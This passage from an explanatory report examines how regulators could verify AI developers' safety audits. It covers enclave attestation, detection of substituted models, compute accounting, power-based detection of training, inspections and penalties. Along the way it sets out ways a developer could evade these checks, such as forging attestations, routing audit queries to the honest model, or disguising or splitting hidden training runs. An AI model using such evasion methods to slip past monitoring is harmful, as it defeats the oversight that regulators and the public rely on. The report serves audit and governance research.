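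A successful physical attack could do damage well beyond one machine. With a single chip's signing key, a developer could produce a report of a test that never took place, with a made-up score, and every signature, measurement and random number would look correct. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only if it learns of the theft. A physical attack might also reveal the auditor's questions.

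An opportunistic developer might still decide against breaking into an enclave, because it takes specialists and equipment, whereas altering a log may take one person a few minutes. Any of the people involved could also later talk to a regulator. A malicious developer would accept that risk, so an attestation from a machine in that developer's own building is weak evidence.

### Third-party hosting

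The simplest remedy is to run the test in a data centre that belongs to neither side. The developer would then need the host's help to tamper with the machine. This is practical for testing a finished model, which may need only one machine for a few days, but much harder for training, which can occupy a whole data centre for months.

Moving the test requires the developer to send its weights to a building it does not control, where the host could attack the enclave to steal them. A developer may reasonably object, since a leaked model is a far greater loss than 200 leaked questions. Cloud companies may also not be neutral hosts, because several large ones develop competing models or own shares in AI developers, and nearly all of them want the developers as customers. A government laboratory or a university might be more neutral, but it would probably have less experience protecting such valuable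 files.

### Evidence of location

Third-party hosting helps only if the test runs on the host's machine, and an ordinary attestation doesn't establish this. It identifies the software, and the certificate confirms that the chip is genuine, but neither shows where the chip is.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of connecting to enclaves. A user could check a legitimate server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In an audit, the auditor's questions could go to a machine in the developer's own building even though the auditor had checked one somewhere else.

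An auditor could visit the data centre, record each chip's public key and later accept reports only from those chips. This would stop the developer from using another machine's key, but not from moving a recorded chip or stealing its key.

Response times can provide further evidence of a chip's location. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a nearby computer within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. This can confirm the chip's region but not its building. The attestations that Jin and colleagues measured are far too slow for this, because a reply that takes 0.1 seconds could come from 15,000 kilometres away. The chip would need a faster way to sign responses. And if the developer had copied the chip's key, another computer nearby could answer in its place.

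### Tamper-evident casing

An auditor can also seal the machine so that opening it leaves a visible mark. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware, because no device can resist every attack. Similarly, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors try to make sure they would notice if nuclear material were stolen, though they do not make theft impossible.

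An auditor can tell that a seal has been broken only by inspecting it. If the auditor visits every three months, a developer could break a seal in January and launch its model in February, and the auditor would find out in April. The developer could also claim that a technician broke the seal while replacing a faulty part. The auditor would need a rule for this, such as allowing repairs only when its own staff are present. This is easy to manage for one machine sealed for a week of testing, but a data centre with thousands of machines would need repairs all the time.

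Some researchers want to build the protection into the hardware. In one proposal that Ansari reviews, a second processor inside a sealed case watches everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect than security circuits spread across the whole chip, but anyone who defeated it would defeat the entire system. Ansari notes that no one has published how much it would slow the AI chip. He rates this kind of hardware as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

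### Sampling chips and machines

Inspectors could remove some chips at random and examine them in a laboratory, which may destroy them. If a developer has tampered with ten of its 10,000 chips, the inspectors would have to examine about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. Few companies would agree to lose that many. Inspecting chips also won't reveal an attack that leaves no mark on them.

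Random choice is more useful for choosing which machine runs the test. If the developer has 1,000 suitable machines and has tampered with ten, a randomly chosen machine has a 99% chance of being sound. The auditor needs to record the chips' public keys beforehand, and should start the test immediately after choosing, with someone in the room, before the developer can tamper with the chosen machine. To be confident of cheating successfully, the developer would have to tamper with nearly all its machines in advance, which would involve more people and be harder to hide.

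The auditor can also combine methods, for example by running all 200 questions in an enclave and demanding cryptographic proofs for ten answers chosen at random. The proofs do not depend on the hardware, so they could reveal that the developer had faked many of the answers even if it had broken into the enclave.

### Enclaves with several GPUs

All these precautions are easier with a single machine, but the largest models don't fit on one chip. The H100 in the Google trial has 80 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of what a model with 405 billion parameters needs. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange data, so a secure enclave has to protect the links between them as well as the chips.

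Sources disagree about whether a GPU enclave can use several GPUs, mostly because they describe different generations of hardware. In June 2025, *Attestable Audits* reported that it could not. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe a partial exception on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100). A customer could reserve every GPU in a machine, and the system treated the links between them as private because nobody else was using them.

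Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt those links. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model in an enclave that covered eight B200 chips. Together the chips have more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 405-billion-parameter model. Yin and Wang used B300 chips, which customers can divide into secure groups of one, two, four or eight.

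Yin and Wang also found that the attestation covers neither the software that controls the switches between the GPUs nor the routes that software sets up. The host runs this software, so if the developer is the host, it controls a part of the system that the auditor cannot check.

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the enclave to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and IBM Cloud among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's enclave technology. Nvidia, the manufacturer, claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that a rack runs almost as fast with encryption as without it.

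Enclaves that span several machines are less developed. Asad and Grunseid did not measure them but expect them to be harder to run efficiently. Trask and colleagues call them the next milestone. An auditor can therefore test many large models in one machine, and probably larger ones in a Rubin rack, but cannot yet rely on an enclave to cover a training run that uses thousands of chips.

Estimates of the slowdown also differ widely:

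| Source | Hardware | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Running an 8-billion-parameter model | 35–63% |
| Yin and Wang | B300s | Running several models | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Running a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Running inside an enclave hardly slows a GPU's calculations. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from moving data and instructions between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer to send, so software that sends many small instructions slows down most. Standard software lost 30% to 40% of its speed in some of their tests, and better settings removed nearly all of the loss. Schambach and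 colleagues measured the largest loss when the model handled one request at a time and the smallest when it handled 64.

Asad and Grunseid work for one company that sells enclave computing, and Yin and Wang work for another, so both teams have a reason to show that the slowdown is manageable. But even the worst figure in the table, a 63% loss of speed, would matter little to an auditor. A test would take about 2.7 times as long, while FlashProve's cryptographic proofs take 70 to 95 times as long as running the model normally.

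The figure for training suggests that enclaves could also protect the signing keys that the recording program in *Training Witnesses* uses on the developer's machine. An enclave could protect them better than the scrambled code the program relies on, at least for training runs small enough to fit in one machine.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

None of these protections work if someone can forge the chip's signature. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December 2026 raised this possibility. The companies found weaknesses that have always existed in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. They say the public faces no immediate threat. They have told the US government but are withholding their methods and named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on attestations.

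Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods common in signatures and encrypted connections. The NSA's approved lists omit these curves, and it told operators to look for algorithms not on the lists. It still allowed a larger curve and RSA, an older method, as temporary substitutes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same substitutes and the advisory might have looked similar without any new discovery. This is a good objection, and the public wording fits either reading.

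If the weaknesses do affect attestation signatures, a developer that knew how to exploit them could forge a report without opening a machine. Sealing the machine, hosting it elsewhere or sampling its chips would not prevent this. The auditor would need evidence that doesn't rely on the signature. For example, its own staff could start the test and read the result directly from the machine.

Weak encryption would cause a different problem, because an eavesdropper can record data now and decrypt it later. The *Attestable Audits* prototype used one of the 256-bit curves to protect the model and the questions on their way into the enclave. If Valsorda is right, anyone who recorded a real audit with the same design might eventually be able to read both. The researchers mention that a real system could use post-quantum methods instead.

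Replacing the encryption is probably easier than replacing the signing method, because the encryption runs in software that the auditor and developer can update. The signing method may be built into the chip or its firmware, in which case the auditor has to wait for the manufacturer to replace it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its enclave technology.

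Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Until attestation also moves to those standards, an auditor of either company is at a disadvantage, because the developer knows about weaknesses that the auditor does not. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings, but an auditor who treats the developer as a possible adversary cannot rely on that. The auditor could ask the government agencies that have seen the findings whether a given attestation method is still safe.

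## Substituted models and undisclosed training runs

Cryptographic proofs and attestations cover only the model the developer submits. A developer can therefore pass a flawless audit and still deceive the public, either by serving customers a different model or by training another one that the auditor doesn't know about.

Outsiders can test for a substituted model because customers receive its outputs. An undisclosed model's outputs may never leave the company, so the auditor has to look for the computing power used to train it.

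### Comparing the audited and the served model

Language models choose words partly at random, so two answers to the same question usually differ even when one model wrote both. An auditor who wants to know whether two models are the same has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send 25 prompts to both a reference model and an online service, about ten times each. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token, and calculate

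distance = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the service's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two groups).

Suppose 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average within each group, but at only 9 positions across the groups. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero for identical models. To find out how large the distance can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly compares the reference model with itself, then sets a limit that an honest service would exceed only 5% of the time.

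In simulations with about 250 answers from each side, the test detected altered models, such as quantised ones, at a median rate of 77.4%. It caught nearly every swap of one model for another, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some close relatives in Meta's Llama family. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after just 42 training steps. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. They found that 11 services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test does not reveal the cause, which could be a compressed model or a mistake in the settings.

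The method needs only answers, so it could work for a secret model. A secure enclave running the audited weights could produce the reference answers, and the auditor could collect the others through ordinary customer accounts.

However, sending the same question ten times is unusual, so a dishonest provider could notice it and route those questions to the right model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending 100 ordinary user questions once each. For every question, the auditor generates 100 answers on its own copy of the model, ranks them by how unlikely their words are, and sees where the service's answer would fall in the ranking. If the service uses the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so answers that bunch together in the rankings probably came from another model.

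Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's detection rate over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. For 4-bit copies of three models, the average was 39% to 64%. For 8-bit copies it was only 5% to 13%, little better than the 5% rate of false alarms. When the provider secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules, the average was 86% to 90%. That is encouraging for safety audits, but Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knew the method and tried to defeat it.

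### Honest differences between services

Companies can legitimately change a model's output by adjusting the temperature (how much randomness the model uses), penalising repeated words, adding a system prompt with standing instructions, or compressing the weights to save money. Some products also route easy questions to a smaller model. If a company discloses this routing, the auditor has to test each model and the rule for choosing between them, because there is no single model to compare with. Undisclosed routing, even when honest, can look the same as the random substitution that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes among its attacks on audits.

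Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two by assuming that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones. Their audit has four steps:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and runs the claimed model over each answer to measure how surprising its words are.
2. For each answer, it calculates z, the actual surprise minus the expected surprise, divided by the standard deviation.
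3. It finds the one temperature at which the z scores for the whole batch average about zero. This absorbs most of the effect of honest settings.
4. It counts the answers whose z score is still above 3. The service fails if there are more than five to eight of these, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

To set that limit, the researchers ran the true model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and chose the limit that the most unusual one needed to pass. They then tested 26 real services with no known peculiarities, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip.

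The table shows how often the audit detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers. The claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B, except in the last row, where it was Gemma-4-31B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
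| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative of Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 100% |

This is a large improvement on the two earlier tests. Mei and colleagues adapted those tests to allow for the same honest settings, but neither ever detected a substitution when the main substitute models supplied 10% of short answers. The new audit does worst against the previous release of the same model. Even when the developer's platform took a quarter of its long answers from that release and the auditor sent 400 requests, the audit detected the substitution only 7% of the time. A developer that wants to replace an audited checkpoint would probably use another checkpoint of the same model, which may be even harder to distinguish.

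Audit results also depend heavily on which configurations count as honest. When the researchers left repetition penalties off the list, the model developer's own service failed 27% of audits with short answers. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Services using 4-bit weights nearly always passed with short answers. The audit is designed to tolerate compressed weights, which are on the list of honest configurations.

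An auditor has to decide in advance which changes to the model matter. Compression may be harmless unless the audited score was close to the limit, but a system prompt could remove a safeguard. If the developer had to declare its settings, the auditor could allow for fewer configurations and set a stricter limit.

These tests mostly use ordinary conversation, code and mathematics. If a company used a different model only for questions about hacking, its other answers would look normal. To detect this, the auditor would need to send some hacking questions through accounts the company cannot link to the audit.

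### Fingerprints and published commitments

An auditor can check individual answers if the developer cooperates. A model picks each token by combining its probabilities with random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the auditor and the service agree on the seed. The auditor runs the question and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random numbers, and sees which token the copy would have picked at each position. For an honest service, more than 98% of the tokens match. Most mismatches are near-ties that rounding can explain, so a large gap between the auditor's choice and the service's suggests a different model or setting.

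This method distinguishes a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, less than a page of text. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, take 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The auditor still has to decide which differences are acceptable, because for one model, switching to a different but legitimate software package produced deviations about as large as those from storing the working memory less precisely.

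In a second method, the service sends a compressed summary of the model's activations with its answer, and the auditor recomputes the summary to check that it matches. This needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the true model over it and send a summary that matches perfectly. A match shows that the model could process the text, not that it wrote it. Running the true model as well removes the savings from a cheaper substitute, but this deters only a company that cheats to cut costs.

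Both methods require a trusted copy of the weights. For a secret model, the auditor would have to hold the weights or do the recomputation in an enclave.

The developer could instead publish a commitment to the weights it serves, and a new one whenever it updates them. Anyone could check whether the commitment matched the audited model. The commitment alone would not show which weights produced an answer, so the developer would also have to prove this on request, using a system such as FlashProve, or supply an attestation.

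If a developer used another model for 10% of its answers, 44 random challenges would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers. Unlike a statistical comparison, random challenges work equally well however similar the two models are. As with sampled proofs of test results, the developer would have to commit to its answers before the challenges.

### Compute accounting

Neither a fingerprint nor a commitment helps with a model that only the company's staff use. The auditor can check every model on the developer's list, but no test of those models can show that the list is complete, because a hidden model need not affect them.

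Large training runs need a great deal of computing power, and auditors can count chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite a 2023 proposal by Shavit to verify compliance with rules on large-scale training by monitoring computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how auditors can add up the work that the operator has declared and they have verified, then compare the total with what the chips could have done. If the remaining capacity is too small for a large training run, the operator did not carry one out on those chips.

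The auditor needs several kinds of records for this:

- **A chip register** records who owns each chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a version in which owners must report every purchase, transfer and disposal.
- **Billing records** show how many hours each customer used. Ansari rates these as usable now, because cloud companies already keep them, but they do not cover a developer's own data centres or combine one customer's use of several clouds.
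- **Network records** can reveal traffic that the declared work does not explain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that devices approved by both sides log a random sample of the data passing between servers.
- **Power readings** can come from a meter that the operator does not control.
- **Measurements on the chip** would be the most direct evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips sign a record of how much computation they do, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would add receipts showing which data they processed.

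Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari notes that firmware can access these counters, which engineers designed for debugging rather than to resist tampering.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. It declares that they trained one model for 30 days at 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of their maximum speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

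10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

The estimated total is just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the true utilisation was 35% rather than 40%, the total falls to 9.1 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The difference is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token of training data), that is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about three trillion tokens. An error of five percentage points in the utilisation estimate could therefore hide a training run of that size.

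The developer's figure may also be wrong for an innocent reason. Chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results in memory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator might report a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. This gap is almost four times as large as the five-point error. An auditor who saw only the two totals could not tell repeated calculations from a second training run.

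At full speed, the 10,000 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the auditor also has to explain the 60% of capacity that the developer says it did not use. Training normally runs well below a chip's maximum speed. The auditor can replay part of the declared run on similar hardware to estimate how fast it should have gone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists unexpectedly slow work as one sign that the chips were also doing something else.

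### Estimating hidden work from power use

Every calculation uses energy, but a power meter can't show exactly how much computation took place, because the energy per operation varies widely with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to rule out, assuming that the declared work really took place.

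On an Nvidia A100, declared work in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The auditor has to accept any total that honest work at the upper figure could explain. If the declared work really runs at the lower figure, the difference is available for hidden work, which can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation in an 8-bit format. As a share of the chips' 16-bit capacity, the hidden work can be at most the smaller of

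h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h),

where h is the declared utilisation. The first expression is the limit set by energy, including 0.26 for uncertainty about the power that an idle chip uses. The second is the limit set by time, doubled because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast.

With h at 0.40, the two limits are 1.11 and 1.20. If the 10,000 chips behaved like the A100, an auditor using the meter could not rule out 1.11 × 2.6 × 10²⁵, or about 2.9 × 10²⁵, hidden operations, almost three times the declared run. If the hidden work also used the 16-bit format, the limit would be 0.60, which is all the remaining capacity, so the auditor would learn nothing from the meter beyond what a count of the chips shows.

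An operator may not be able to reach these upper limits, but Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. For this cluster, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, as much as the declared run. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit fell to 0.059, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about the same as the five-point error in utilisation. So power readings are weak evidence by themselves but fairly useful once the auditor has verified the declared work in detail.

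### Recognising training

An auditor can also use power readings to check whether a developer is training a model on chips it says are serving users. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use follows a regular rhythm, whereas the power used to serve users depends on when requests arrive.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as temperature, memory use and power. They trained a classifier on 1,404 runs and improved it over five rounds. In each round, they invented new ways to disguise training and then trained the classifier to recognise them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead used a probe that measures a chip's electric current ten million times a second. Both methods learn from examples of training, so they may miss a disguise that is not among those examples.

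*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) removes the need for such examples by recording the declared work and flagging anything that looks different. The fourth method, from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), needs only one meter for a whole site. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls. The method tracks this rhythm even when its speed changes.

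| Source | Where the readings came from | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy over all the work tested | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Current probe, 17 language models | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | At least 98% detected with a second test, according to Kimpson |
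| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200 chip | Detected in all samples | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | 87% of runs detected within a day, for the best disguise |

The last result suggests that hiding a training run can almost double its cost, since the most successful disguise required 93% more computation to train a small model equally well. But that figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters. In the simulation, the main training run also accounted for 90% of the site's peak power use from AI work, and a smaller run among many other jobs would be harder to find. Equipment that smooths a site's power use, which some operators may install to protect the electricity grid, could also hide the rhythm unless the auditor put a meter closer to the chips.

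False alarms would be a serious problem on a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags about 3% of other work as training, so if 10,000 chips were all serving customers, it would flag around 300 of them. Auditors would need to combine readings from many chips or wait for repeated alarms before investigating.

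These methods also differ in how much trust in the operator they require. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can alter the chip's readings, which would require new protections in the hardware. An outside probe avoids that assumption, but Kimpson's method needs a reference recording made on the operator's own chips. When he added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm limit, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training. It still detected ordinary training, so a routine check would not have exposed the problem. The auditor therefore has to control the chips while making the recording.

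### Runs that the accounts would miss

Compute accounting is best at exposing a large, undeclared run on registered chips. In the worked example, a second run of 10²⁵ operations would double the declared total and take up nearly two-thirds of the remaining capacity. An auditor who had replayed parts of the declared run would have good reason to ask why that run was so slow.

Small fine-tunes are far below this level. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 405 billion parameters once on 160 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 10,000 chips could do this in a tenth of a second at 40% utilisation, and more than three million such fine-tunes could fit within the five-point error. A monitor on every chip might detect one, since Kimpson's detected episodes as short as five seconds, but the auditor would have to find that alarm among the false ones.

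When a developer rents chips, the cloud company holds records of their use. If a developer split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations equally among three cloud companies, each would see only 4 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold. The auditor would need all three sets of records and a way to show that the three customers were the same company. Each cloud company would also have to recognise the work as training.

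Unregistered chips do not appear in the accounts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that a developer could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones to push a run over a threshold unnoticed. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, for example, the registered chips might perform 9 × 10²⁴ and the others 1.5 × 10²⁴. A large unregistered cluster would be harder to hide. At the 1,100 watts per chip that Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume in their simulation, 10,000 chips would draw about 11 megawatts. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. A few hundred old chips in an ordinary office building would be much harder to notice, and finding them might require a whistleblower.

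On registered chips, undisclosed training is hardest to detect when it is disguised as serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training generating answers, so the chips may be doing the same kind of work as when they serve users. The power methods look for the pattern of ordinary training and may miss this. The auditor could recompute a random sample of the answers the developer says it served, using the same fingerprints that detect substituted models. This would help show that the developer did the work it declared, but not that customers had asked for it.

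No one appears to have published a field test of compute accounting against an operator trying to hide a run in a working data centre. The closest experiments used single chips or groups of up to eight. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham were planning to measure real training on many chips with an outside meter, but they did not yet have the equipment.

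## Inspection powers, penalties and auditor independence

Compute accounting would probably miss a few hundred unregistered chips in an office building. An inspector on site could still find them, and an employee who knew about the project could report it. Both would need legal protection, because the company could otherwise turn the inspector away and fire the employee.

### Visits, interviews and whistleblowers

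A developer that knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment or reschedule work. If inspectors might come on any day, the developer has to be ready for them all year. The chance that at least one visit falls during a 30-day undeclared training run is about 29% with four visits a year on random days, and about 64% with twelve.

Inspectors who arrive during a hidden run may miss it, because an engineer can stop the job while they sign in at reception. Visits are more useful for finding things that take longer to hide, such as unregistered chips or broken seals. Inspectors can also compare what they see with evidence the company doesn't control, such as readings from an independent power meter.

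The European Commission already has such powers in competition cases. Its inspectors can arrive unannounced, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents. In 2006 they sealed a room overnight at the energy company E.ON and found the seal damaged the next morning. E.ON suggested innocent causes, such as vibrations and a cleaning product. The Commission fined it €38 million without having to prove that anyone had taken a document. A similar rule for sealed AI hardware would make breaking a seal expensive even if nobody could prove why the seal was broken.

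Interviews can reveal records that the company never handed over. An auditor might ask three engineers separately which checkpoints existed in March, then compare their answers with the company's list. In a voluntary audit, an engineer who lies to protect the company risks little. If the law required truthful answers, the same lie could lead to a fine or a criminal conviction, and managers could not rely on every engineer to repeat it. But engineers could still say they don't remember, and many would answer more cautiously with a lawyer present.

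A whistleblower can tell an auditor what to ask about. If each person involved in a fraud has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is about 10% for a fraud that needs two people and about 79% for one that needs 30. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is optimistic because managers would choose people they trust. Still, technical checks make whistleblowing more likely, because a developer would probably need a team to fake a training record, a power reading and an attestation that all agree.

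The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on what they have done about each report.

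SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed unregistered chips would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also offers no reward. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, but 30% of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which is probably too little to compensate a senior AI engineer for a lost career.

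### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason not to upset the company that awards it. Economists including Esther Duflo tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

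The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. Smoke is also far easier to remeasure than a model's hacking ability. But the experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can produce false reports and that a regulator can fix much of the problem without replacing the auditors. An AI regulator could likewise charge developers a levy and assign auditors itself.

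Using several audit teams can help or hurt, depending on who controls their reports. Suppose three teams work independently and each has a 50% chance of spotting a particular fraud. If all three publish, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one exposes it. If the developer hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, there is an 87.5% chance that the published report misses the fraud. The teams also need separate evidence, because three teams that receive the same incomplete records will probably all miss the same thing.

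### Deterrence and the size of the fine

A developer that weighs gains against losses has no reason to cheat if

p × P > G,

where p is the chance of detection, P is the penalty and G is the gain. The earlier formula based on Aumann and Lindell's work, G / (G + P), assumed that a developer loses the gain when the auditor catches it. A company caught a year after a launch has usually kept the revenue, so the simpler condition is more realistic.

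California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The law caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

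Suppose a false statement lets a company launch a model three months early, and the early launch is worth $100 million. Even if the state were certain to detect the lie, the fine would be at most $1 million. The attorney general would have to prove 100 separate violations for the fines to match the gain.

Illinois has a slightly higher maximum. Its new law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows the chance of detection needed to deter the $100 million lie, assuming a company turnover of $20 billion.

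| Law | Maximum fine | If the company keeps the gain | If detection cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Impossible | 99% |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | Impossible | 97% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 17% | 14% |

No audit method detects close to 99% of attempts by a capable cheater, so the two state fines cannot deter this lie by themselves. The EU's maximum fine could deter it if the Commission were willing to impose it.

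SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so investors or customers might sue a company that has also been fined, and bad publicity could cost it far more than $1 million. These losses probably matter more to a well-known company than the fine does, but they are hard to predict, and a company under financial pressure may decide to risk them. A regulator that can stop a launch has a more reliable deterrent because it can remove the gain from launching, as US regulators could by refusing to approve Volkswagen's new diesels.

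### Current rules

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Compulsory access | After a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nobody, as it requires no audit | None for auditors; the state receives summaries and incident reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The developer | The law sets access requirements for the audit | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
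| EU AI Act | The Commission, if it decides to evaluate a model | Documents and the model on request, including source code | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | The developer | None | No penalty under the accord |

California's law works best when the developer is honest or reluctant to lie in writing. Each large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. It must summarise its risk assessments before a launch and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The developer may black out trade secrets in its published documents but must keep the full versions for five years. Those versions could help a later investigation, but the law does not require them to be tamper-evident.

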